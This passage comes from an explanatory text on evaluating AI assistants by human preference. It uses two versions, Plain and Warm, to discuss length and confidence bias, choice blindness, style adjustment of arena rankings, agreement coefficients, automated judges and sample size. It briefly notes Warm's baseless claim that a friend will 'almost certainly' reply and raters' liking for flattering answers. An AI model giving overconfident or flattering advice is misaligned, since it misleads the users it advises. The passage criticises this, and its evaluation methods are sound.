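| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The authors' figures are uncertain, since they checked only about 60 answers in each style and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the crowdworkers' figures and the authors' grows from about 5 points to 22 as the tone becomes more confident, which is hard to explain unless the tone affected how carefully the crowdworkers checked or how much they believed.

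Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but a rater who already likes an answer may describe it as assertive, so this doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues also found signs that one judgment can affect another. When they showed some annotators an answer written for a different prompt, it should have lost marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, yet annotators marked it down on both. A rater who finds Plain cold could likewise judge its advice more harshly.

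Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, which avoids arguments over which answers are wrong. They reported a bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines what people rely on, which is closer to a downstream effect than ratings are.

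Confidence can also fail to persuade, as in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). People may have more reason to resist an accusation than a recipe. If Warm told the woman with certainty that the quarrel was her fault, its confidence might lose it votes.

### Expectations

People also judge a system by what they expected from it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) assigned 162 people to one of six GPT or Claude models. Before using the model, each person read a page describing it or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. They then used their assigned model for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message about a job, and inventing funny acronyms.

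Participants whose model had been oversold initially rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those whose model had been undersold. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The description had no clear effect on the quality of participants' work, which was better when the actual model was stronger.

The researchers then tested what predicted how people's impressions changed from before the tasks to after. They measured impressions on two scales, one for usefulness and ease of use and one for intelligence. Each coefficient is how many standard deviations higher or lower the change in impression was when a predictor was one standard deviation higher.

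| Predictor | Usefulness and ease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence about working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to performance, because the first set of ratings measured what people expected, so a change in rating is already close to a measure of surprise. If an excellent model performs as everyone expected, its ratings won't change. Morabito and colleagues respond that expectations and impressions were measured with different questions at different times. This reduces the problem, but the two are still closely related.

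The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only weakly with human raters' grades (about 0.30), although the humans agreed with one another no better. Such noise hides real relationships, so performance may matter more than the table suggests.

Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards partly measures expectations. The effect is probably smaller on Chatbot Arena, where the models are anonymous. But voters may still recognise a model's style, and their expectations of chatbots in general seem to have risen. For Plain and Warm, blinding keeps an announcement about "our most caring assistant yet" from influencing the raters, but the company's users would read it.

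### Stated reasons and choice blindness

The company could ask its raters why they chose Warm. PRISM's participants did something similar, scoring how much qualities such as factuality and helpfulness had influenced each choice. Chen and colleagues found that these scores followed participants' ratings of the chosen answer on the same quality (a standardised coefficient of 0.55) much more closely than they followed measurable differences between the answers, such as length (0.045). A rater who says "I chose it because it was helpful" may be reporting their impression accurately without knowing that a numbered list helped to create it.

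In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested stated reasons more aggressively, using a method from psychology called *choice blindness*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify it, but on four of the 20 trials the page secretly showed the response they had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In one trial, a participant chose a response that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star" by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised that response for its specific and accurate information.

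Wu sorted the 200 justifications by which response they described:

| What the justification described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of the trials, people defended a choice they hadn't made by citing merits of the response they had rejected. A fluent, specific reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused a choice. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, though, since participants made them before any swap. A third of the justifications still fitted the original choice, which suggests those participants remembered something about it even though they didn't object to the swap.

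The setup also made the swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one response, under a heading that said the participant had selected it, and people may trust a website over their memory of a stranger's chat. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including some who mentioned them only in a questionnaire at the end. Language models did most of this classification, although Wu reports manual checks. Raters who can still see both responses while explaining their choice would probably catch more swaps.

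Raters' written reasons for choosing between Plain and Warm are most useful as ideas to test. If many raters mention sympathy, the company can remove Warm's sympathetic opening, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether new raters still prefer Warm.

### Adjusting for length and style

The company can also look for the influence of length in the votes it already has. Suppose Warm's response was the longer one for 30 of the 40 requests, and Plain's was longer for the other 10. With five raters, the 200 judgements might divide like this:

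| | Judgements | Wins for Warm | Warm's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm's response is longer | 150 | 92 | 61.3% |
| Plain's response is longer | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| All requests | 200 | 112 | 56.0% |

Each version does better when its response is longer, and Warm's is longer three times as often. To estimate what would happen at equal length, the company can fit the model

P(Warm wins) = σ(β + γd), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

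Here d is 1 when Warm's response is longer and −1 when Plain's is. The number β measures Warm's advantage at equal length, γ measures the advantage that goes with being longer, and σ turns their sum into a probability. The calculation has three steps:

1. When Warm is longer, its odds of winning are 92 to 58. The natural logarithm of 92/58 is 0.461, so β + γ = 0.461.
2. When Plain is longer, Warm's odds are 20 to 30. The logarithm of 20/30 is −0.405, so β − γ = −0.405.
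3. Adding the two equations and halving gives β = 0.028, and subtracting them and halving gives γ = 0.433.

At equal length d is 0, and σ(0.028) is 50.7%. After adjustment, almost nothing remains of Warm's 6-point margin.

This result is fragile because the second row of the table has only 10 requests. If Warm had won 25 of those 50 judgements instead of 20, its adjusted win rate would have been 55.7%. A fuller analysis would use the difference in word count instead of 1 or −1. It could also add terms for lists or bold text, but 40 requests are too few to estimate many such terms.

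Large public rankings use the same method with a separate β for every model, which is called the Bradley–Terry model. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, examined why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and found that the ranking changed after adjusting for length and formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

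The size of the adjustment depends on which votes are used to estimate it. *RSI Arena* estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 in one stage of its voting and 0.394 in another, compared with the 0.249 that Chatbot Arena published in 2024. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models that complete programmers' code, adjusting for length and response time barely changed the ranking's main tiers. The company therefore shouldn't apply a coefficient from a public ranking to advice about friendship.

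*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied a more detailed adjustment to Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. It used about 127,000 votes on 116 models and adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together. The adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places.

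They also found that cues are hard to separate. When they considered bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they accounted for other formatting, and to 11% when they also accounted for length and language. Odds that are 11% higher would raise a 50% win rate to about 52.6%. The association with varied vocabulary was larger, at 17%, although a voter has to read the answer to notice it.

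### Does adjustment remove real quality?

A longer answer may win because it is more useful. Warm's suggested wording for the apology makes the answer longer, but a rater who chooses Warm for that wording is rewarding its content. The length adjustment would attribute some of this preference to length, because it counts useful words and padding alike.

The PRISM data give this objection some support. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers in the written comments of 24% of participants, and requests for shorter ones in those of 7%. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Length therefore seems to be a preference some people can state and act on, so it would be a mistake to treat it only as a bias.

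Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. Bold text adds no information, but it may be more common in well-organised answers or make the important sentence easier to find.

If adjusting rankings for style mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with independent tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues did not find better agreement. Such tests may miss qualities that matter in ordinary conversation, so the result doesn't prove that the raw rankings are better either. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both, which seems right, because a large difference between them shows that a model's position depends heavily on its style, or on something that goes with it.

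If the company wants to know which version people prefer as it stands, 56% is the relevant estimate for Warm, since users would receive its longer responses. The adjusted 50.7% is more relevant to whether Warm would still win if both versions wrote equally long answers. The company could test that more directly by instructing Warm to keep to Plain's length and running the comparison again. It could also test a version of Plain padded with sentences that add nothing. If the padding wins votes, raters are rewarding length itself. If the padding doesn't win votes but the shortened Warm loses its lead, the words Warm cut were probably useful.

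### What Warm's 56% could reflect

With only five raters and 40 requests, the 56% preference for Warm could be partly due to chance. If the preference is real, Warm may give better advice, or raters may have liked its sympathy, length or confident tone. They may also have liked hearing that the person asking was in the right, since people often prefer flattering answers.

These explanations would lead the company to different decisions. If raters chose Warm for its suggested apologies, the company could add them to Plain without the long introduction. If they chose it for its claim that a friend will "almost certainly" reply, the company should probably remove that claim, even if Warm loses some votes, because Warm has no basis for it.

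## How much do raters agree, and what does agreement prove?

Warm won 112 of the 200 judgements, but that total doesn't show how often the five raters agreed. They could have reached it by splitting three to two on all 40 requests, or by being unanimous on 39 of them. If they were nearly always unanimous, they probably saw the same differences between the responses, but if they always split three to two, they may have been guessing or wanted different things from advice.

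### Cohen's κ for two raters

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two of the five raters, Ana and Ben, made these choices:

| | Ben chose Warm | Ben chose Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chose Warm | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Ana chose Plain | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Ana and Ben agreed on 16 + 10 = 26 of the 40 pairs, or 65%. But they would have agreed on many pairs by chance. Ana chose Warm 55% of the time and Ben chose it 60% of the time. If their choices were independent, we would expect both to choose Warm on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of pairs and both to choose Plain on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%, for a total agreement of 51%.

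An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this chance agreement. The usual one for two raters is *Cohen's κ* (kappa):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raters' observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben, κ = (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.29, which puts them about 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

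### Larger panels and missing judgements

Cohen's κ measures agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories. Fleiss' κ extends it to larger panels. Every item needs the same number of judgements, but different people can judge different items. Fleiss' κ estimates chance agreement from the panel's overall share of votes for each category, instead of each person's own share.

Five raters form ten pairs. If four of them choose Warm and one chooses Plain, six of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that request is 60% despite the clear majority. A three-to-two split gives 40%. If the panel is unanimous on 8 requests, splits four to one on 16, and splits three to two on another 16, average agreement is 60%. If 56% of all votes go to Warm, chance agreement is 0.56² + 0.44² = 50.7%, and Fleiss' κ is about 0.19.

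*Krippendorff's α* (alpha) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. It allows for missing judgements, so it suits studies in which each participant sees only some of the items. It also works with rating scales, because a researcher can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

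The choice of coefficient barely matters for Ana and Ben. Cohen's κ is 0.286, Fleiss' κ is 0.284 and Krippendorff's α is 0.293.

### When almost every label is the same

κ can be close to zero even when raters almost never disagree. In an example from Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, a test of whether AI assistants know when to apply a remembered preference, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations made properly controlled comparisons. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but κ was 0. Someone who accepts everything will agree with someone who accepts 99.5% exactly 99.5% of the time, so the annotators did no better than chance.

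The same annotators also judged whether the requests in 400 situations were natural and answerable. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with none in common. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance, so κ was −0.010. Both judged the remembered preference still valid in all 400 situations, which makes κ undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. But when they judged whether the preference should apply, which it was meant to do in half the situations, they agreed 99.25% of the time and κ was 0.985.

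A κ of 0 therefore doesn't show that the annotators were careless. They saw almost no badly controlled pairs, so the 99.5% figure doesn't show that both would recognise one.

This problem is likely to come up when raters look for harmful advice, which is usually rare. If two raters each flag 2 of 40 responses as dangerous, but not the same 2, they could still agree on 90% of the responses. If they have no flagged response in common, their κ is about −0.05, which is more informative here because it reflects their failure to agree on any dangerous response. An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the full table of counts and adding enough risky requests that raters have some dangerous responses to find.

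### How much people agree about AI output

Agreement about AI writing is often low. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people chose the more persuasive argument in each of ten pairs drawn from a pool of 50. Every argument was written by AI and supported banning single-use plastics. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, and α was 0.118.

A panel can have a clear majority even when two members agree only 56% of the time, which is close to chance. If every pair of arguments split participants in the same proportion, 56% agreement would mean that about 67% preferred one argument and 33% the other, since 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. Each pair in this study received about 58 judgements on average, enough to identify a majority of that size fairly reliably.

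Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five people with postgraduate degrees to rank reports from six AI research tools. Two experts judged each comparison, and they agreed 55.0% of the time. Several earlier evaluations of such tools reported agreement between 68% and 84%.

Part of the difference comes from which tools the experts compared:

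| Tools in the comparison | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

An evaluator can therefore raise agreement by adding a bad system, without improving the raters or the instructions. Plain and Warm are versions of the same assistant, so the company should expect agreement closer to the 55.3%.

Agreement percentages from studies with different answer options also shouldn't be compared directly, because the options affect how often raters agree by chance. Hwang and colleagues allowed ties and counted a disagreement when only one of the two experts declared a tie. If experts used "better", "worse" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and 55% agreement would give a κ of about 0.33. In a forced choice between two evenly matched options, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 55% gives a κ of 0.10.

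Agreement was lower still in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. They chose between the stories in each pair on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. Agreement averaged 53.8%, with an α of 0.070. An earlier study that defined the five qualities the same way had an α of about 0.72, but its stories varied much more in quality. Its readers also scored each story instead of choosing between two, so the smaller differences in quality may not explain the whole drop.

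### Why raters disagree

An agreement coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. The company could test for at least five causes:

| Cause | Design that helps to detect it |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Record the time spent, and include some pairs with one plainly bad response |
| Unclear instructions | Randomly give raters the old or the rewritten instructions |
| Nearly identical responses | Include pairs with large and small differences, and offer a "no preference" option |
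| Stable differences between people | Have everyone judge the same pairs, then judge them again later |
| One person's inconsistency | Have the same person judge the same pairs again later |

Timing data from the story study suggest that some readers may have been careless. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, and each pair contained about 1,000 words. To finish in 108 seconds, the fastest reader would have had to read more than 550 words a minute, with no time left for the six questions. But one reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, while another preferred it in only 36.7%. Someone clicking at random through 60 pairs would very rarely reach 80%, so at least that reader was responding to something in the stories.

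Petrova and colleagues used a language model to watch for one-word messages and other signs of low effort while participants talked to the chatbots. They removed people who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. This check would miss someone who chatted normally and then voted without thinking.

Raters can disagree because their instructions leave them to judge different things. Hwang's experts initially chose which claims in a report to check against its sources, and an automated judge chose its own. The experts and the judge agreed in 53% to 63% of comparisons about how well the sources supported a report's claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked claims the team had chosen in advance, and they agreed with the automated judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. The follow-up also used different people and a different unit of comparison,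 so the clearer task may not explain the whole gain.

Showing raters their disagreements also helps. Hwang and colleagues returned 151 passages to experts who had disagreed with the automated judge about whether the text was relevant. The experts could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their answer only about 15% to 17% of the time. On questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately, they were less likely to switch and more likely to call the difference subjective. A switch suggests the expert had missed something, though people may also switch because an explanation sounds confident.

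### What repeat ratings can show

When each person judges each pair only once, stable differences between people look the same as inconsistency within one person. If Ana chose Warm and Ben chose Plain, they might always disagree about that request, or one of them might choose differently tomorrow.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge all 40 pairs again a month later, and each repeats 82% of their original choices. This would happen if each had a settled preference about every pair but mistakenly chose the other response 10% of the time. A person's two choices on the same pair match when neither is a mistake or both are, so they match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

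If Ana and Ben had the same settled preferences, they would also agree with each other 82% of the time. They agreed only 65% of the time, so some of their preferences must differ. If *d* is the share of requests on which their preferences differ,

0.82(1 − d) + 0.18d = 0.65,

which gives d ≈ 0.27. They really differ on about 27% of requests, and mistakes account for the rest of their disagreement. If each had repeated only 65% of their own choices, this calculation would give no evidence of a lasting difference between them.

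This model is simplified, because people are more likely to be inconsistent on close pairs. With 40 requests, the estimate of 27% would also be uncertain. The delay matters too, because after an hour Ana might remember her answers, and after a year her taste in advice might have changed. As a practical check, the company could repeat ten pairs after two weeks, mixed with new ones and with the left and right positions swapped.

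### PRISM, HUMAINE and differences between people

Raters who want different things will disagree even if they are careful and consistent. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) to record such differences. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good, and encouraged many of them to discuss their values or a controversial subject.

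Before the conversations, participants scored how important various qualities were in a language model. Most thought factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should match their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Clearer instructions probably wouldn't remove that disagreement, except by telling people to ignore their own views.

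PRISM scores can differ for reasons other than taste. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a long sliding scale adds noise to each person's scores and makes scores from different people harder to compare.

HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues' comparison of chatbots, recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The project belongs to Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied the ones in this study. Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI companies need human raters and should choose them carefully. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, though this interest doesn't make the results wrong.

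Age made a larger difference than politics or ethnicity. A model's rank among the 28 models differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared more ties overall, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

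Demographics look much less important in a later project report, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which uses data up to June 2026. It reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge, such as which qualities they weigh and how readily they name a winner.

These findings are compatible because a characteristic can predict individual choices poorly and still change a group's average. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer a certain model, with equal numbers in each group. Age would then explain only 1% of the variance in individual choices. But the model would win among younger people and lose among older people, and that difference could move it several places in a ranking where scores are close.

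Prolific also tried to predict which of two models a participant would prefer from the text of their conversations. Its best programs were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about the person didn't help much, and neither did having a language model read both responses and pick a winner. The 66% is close to the 65.8% that Chen and colleagues reached on the PRISM data, although they used different features and a different test.

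The 66% ceiling described in the report applies only to the methods Prolific tried. The remaining choices might depend on something the programs couldn't detect, such as whether the advice suited a participant's circumstances, or participants might have chosen differently on another day. Prolific says a study with repeat ratings could separate these explanations, but it hadn't run one.

HUMAINE participants answered five questions about each pair of models, covering task performance, communication style, fluidity, trust and an overall winner. A single statistical factor accounts for 65% of the variance in the answers. This suggests people mostly form one general impression and let it influence every answer. Five ratings in favour of one model are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent ratings would be.

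This 65% describes how closely one person's five answers move together, while the 66% prediction limit is the share of correct predictions in a test where a coin toss gets half right. Someone could give five identical answers whether those answers are easy or impossible to predict from the conversation. Prolific's suggestion that the match between the two figures is "probably not a coincidence" therefore seems unconvincing.

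Some evidence suggests that people have a stable style of judging. Prolific sorted votes by how the four specific ratings related to the overall choice. In some votes the participant favored the same model on every rating, while in others they preferred one model overall but trusted the other more. People who had shown a pattern once were, on average, 2.7 times as likely as chance would predict to show it again with other models and topics. This may reflect how they make decisions, but it could also reflect how they fill in forms, since someone who always clicks the same column to finish quickly would also show a stable pattern.

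Participants in PRISM and HUMAINE wrote their own messages, so different people generally didn't judge the same responses. Despite their large samples, neither dataset can directly show how often two people would agree about the same pair of answers, which the test of Plain and Warm can show with only five raters.

### Raters can agree and be wrong

High agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing, which may not be the quality the evaluator cares about. Suppose all five raters always chose the longer response. They would agree on every request and have a κ of 1. Warm's response is longer for 30 of the 40 requests in the example, so Warm would win 75% of the votes even if no rater considered the advice.

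A confident tone could mislead every rater on a panel in the same way, as it may have misled the crowdworkers who checked answers for Hosking and colleagues. Adding more raters who trust that tone would only make the mistaken verdict look more certain.

Instructions can also raise agreement while making the evaluation worse. If the company told its raters to prefer whichever response contains more sympathetic phrases, they would probably agree more often, but their votes would be weaker evidence of which advice people want. Removing a few raters who kept disagreeing with the others would also raise κ, even if they were the only ones who had noticed a mistake.

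Low agreement can be a valid result. If the company wants to know whether readers prefer Warm, a lasting split between people who want sympathy and people who want brevity is part of the answer, and might lead the company to offer both versions. For a question with a correct answer, such as whether a drug dose is safe, the same level of disagreement would be a serious problem.

When raters tend to give the same verdict on a request, each extra rater adds less information, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of judgements.

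### Automated judges and human readers

Many developers now use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, and they often defend the practice by reporting how well the models agree with human raters. In the plastics study, the automated judge chose the same argument as the human majority 72.0% of the time. The 56.0% agreement between two people is a misleading baseline for that figure, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks. Given the agreement Bamberger and colleagues found, a typical participant would match the majority up to about 67% of the time. The judge's rate was slightly higher, but the study covered only one topic.

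Automated judges also agree less with experts when the comparison is harder. In the study of research tools, the automated judge agreed with the experts in 83.7% of comparisons between the best and worst tools, but only 43.4% of comparisons between the two best. A developer who tested the judge on very different systems might trust it too much when choosing between similar ones.

This went badly wrong in the story study. In each pair, one story came from a *reasoning model*, which is trained to work through a task before answering, and the other from a model without that training. The researchers built an automated judge from several language models, choosing the combination whose scores best matched human ratings of older stories. The correlation was 0.646, which is probably too high because they calculated it on the same ratings they had used to choose the combination.

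On the new stories, the judge favoured the reasoning model in 89.0% of 300 comparisons, while human readers gave it 58.0% of 2,100 votes. The judge gave one verdict per quality for each pair, so even a slightly higher score counted as a full win, whereas the human figure includes every vote. If readers had preferred the reasoning model's story by four votes to three every time, it would have received 57% of the votes but won 100% of the majority decisions.

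The results for individual models are harder to explain in this way. Readers gave DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 only 42.9% of their overall votes against its predecessor V3, although the judge gave R1 the higher average score in 19 of 20 pairs. The 95% interval for R1's share of the votes runs from 33.7% to 50.9%, so the readers' preference for V3 is uncertain, but they showed little sign of the strong preference for R1 that the judge's scores imply.

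All five versions of the judge that the researchers tested favoured the reasoning models, in 77.5% to 96.3% of comparisons. The versions agreed with one another far more than the seven readers did, but three of them used the same underlying model and so were likely to share its biases. Like the consistency of repeated verdicts from ImpactBench's judge, this agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

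Sentence length may be one shared bias. The judge tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models tended to write shorter sentences. Human readers were also more likely to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than the other story's (−0.59). The judge may have exaggerated a cue that people also use, or both may have responded to something else about those stories. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying sentence length while keeping the plot the same.

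If the company wants an automated judge to replace its raters, it should first compare the judge's choices with people's choices on pairs from Plain and Warm. Showing that the judge can tell a good assistant from a terrible one wouldn't be enough. The company should also check the judge's choices on the 10 requests where Plain's response is longer, because a judge that only prefers longer responses would favour Warm on most of the others.

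## What can a small number of judgements show?

Warm's win rate of 56% comes from one sample of raters and requests, and another sample would probably have given a different figure. Five people judged each request, so the 200 judgements aren't independent, which means that knowing one could help predict another. The likely difference between samples is easiest to calculate as if the judgements were independent, and the result shows the greatest precision the company could hope for.

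### If the 200 judgements were independent

The *standard error* of a win rate is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate, which here means the rate among all the readers and requests the company could have sampled. For n independent judgements and a win rate p,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.56 × 0.44/200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, so Warm's runs from about 49% to 63%. If the company repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

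This interval includes 50%, so the result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If readers had no preference between the versions, a gap of 6 points or more in either direction would occur in about one test in ten.

The company's test also had low *statistical power*, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. With 200 independent judgements, Warm needs at least 114 wins for a significant result. If its true win rate is 56%, it would get that many in only about 40% of tests.

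### How many judgements a margin requires

The company can also start from a preference margin δ and calculate how many judgements it needs:

1. If readers have no preference, the standard error is √(0.25/n), which equals 1/(2√n). The result is significant when the win rate is more than z₁₋α/₂ standard errors from 50%. Here α is the false-positive rate the company accepts, and z with a subscript q is the point below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. For α = 5%, z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96.
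2. To succeed with probability 1 − β, the test needs a true win rate another z₁₋β standard errors beyond that threshold. For 90% power, z₁₋β is 1.28.
3. The margin must therefore be (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)/(2√n). Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²/(4δ²).

For 90% power at the 5% level, this simplifies to 2.63/δ². A margin of 0.06 requires 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 judgements. At 80% power, the number falls to about 545. Because the formula squares δ, halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements.

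| True win rate | Independent judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 54% | 1,644 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

A small sample can be adequate when the difference is large. In the 2023 comparison of chatbot and physician replies, clinicians preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Even if the three evaluators of each question had always agreed, leaving only 195 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 73% to 84%. Sampling error over questions can't explain that result, although the sample included only five clinicians.

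Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, were slow to make such calculations. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that most human evaluations in the field used too few items or raters to detect small differences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text, cites a finding that the median human evaluation used 100 texts and that only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis of their results. With one independent judgement per text, 100 texts give 90% power only if the true win rate is about 66% or higher.

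### Five judgements of the same request

Warm does better on some requests than on others. If it gives especially good advice to the woman whose friend has gone quiet, all five raters may choose it, and the fifth vote adds little information to the first four. The *within-prompt correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the votes on a request are. It is 0 if two votes on the same request are no more alike than votes on different requests, and 1 if votes on the same request always match.

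Suppose ρ is 0.3. At a win rate of 56%, this means that two raters agree on about 65% of requests, as Ana and Ben did. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of the win rate. With m judgements per request,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

The *effective sample size*, the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information, is 200/2.2, or about 91. The interval widens to about 46% to 66%, and the power to detect a true win rate of 56% falls to about 20%.

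The company would learn more from additional requests than from additional raters for the same 40:

| Requests | Judgements of each | Total | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | ±10.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 | ±9.4 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 182 | ±7.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | ±6.9 points |

Doubling the number of raters adds 200 judgements but barely narrows the interval. Spreading the original 200 judgements over 200 requests narrows it by a third. With 40 requests and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 40/0.3, or 133, however many people rate the responses, because the company still has only 40 examples of what its users ask.

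Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a similar result for benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with scored answers. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers/K)/n.

Increasing K reduces only the second term, while increasing n reduces both. In Miller's example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and repeated answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Miller writes about repeated answers from a model, but the algebra is the same for repeated votes from people.

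Miller also gives a formula for *clustered standard errors*, which take the correlation from the data, so the company needn't guess ρ. When every request has five votes, the company can get almost the same answer by calculating Warm's share of the votes on each request and treating the 40 shares as its data. If their standard deviation is 33 points, the standard error is 33/√40, or 5.2 points.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. Ignoring the clusters would overstate the effective number of independent questions about ninefold. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% higher than the ordinary one.

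Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, which makes each version give nearly the same answer every time. This changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. In a true-or-false example, a model that was right 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another becomes always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so the questions differ more than before. The company would also be testing responses that its users don't normally receive.

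### Five raters and other readers

The design effect of 2.2 accounts for the choice of requests but ignores the fact that the same five people judged all of them. If one of the five happens to dislike sympathetic language, that taste affects 40 of the 200 votes. The variance of Warm's win rate has three parts:

variance ≈ V(requests)/40 + V(raters)/5 + V(rest)/200.

Suppose readers' individual win rates for Warm have a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two thirds of readers would choose Warm between 48% and 64% of the time. The three parts are then about 0.0018, 0.0013 and 0.0008. Their sum gives a standard error of 6.3 points and an interval from about 44% to 68%.

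Adding requests shrinks the first and last parts but not the second. With only five raters, the estimate of what other readers prefer would still be uncertain by about ±7 points, even with unlimited requests. If 20 raters each judged 10 different requests, the total would still be 200 judgements, but the interval would narrow from ±12.3 points to ±7.6.

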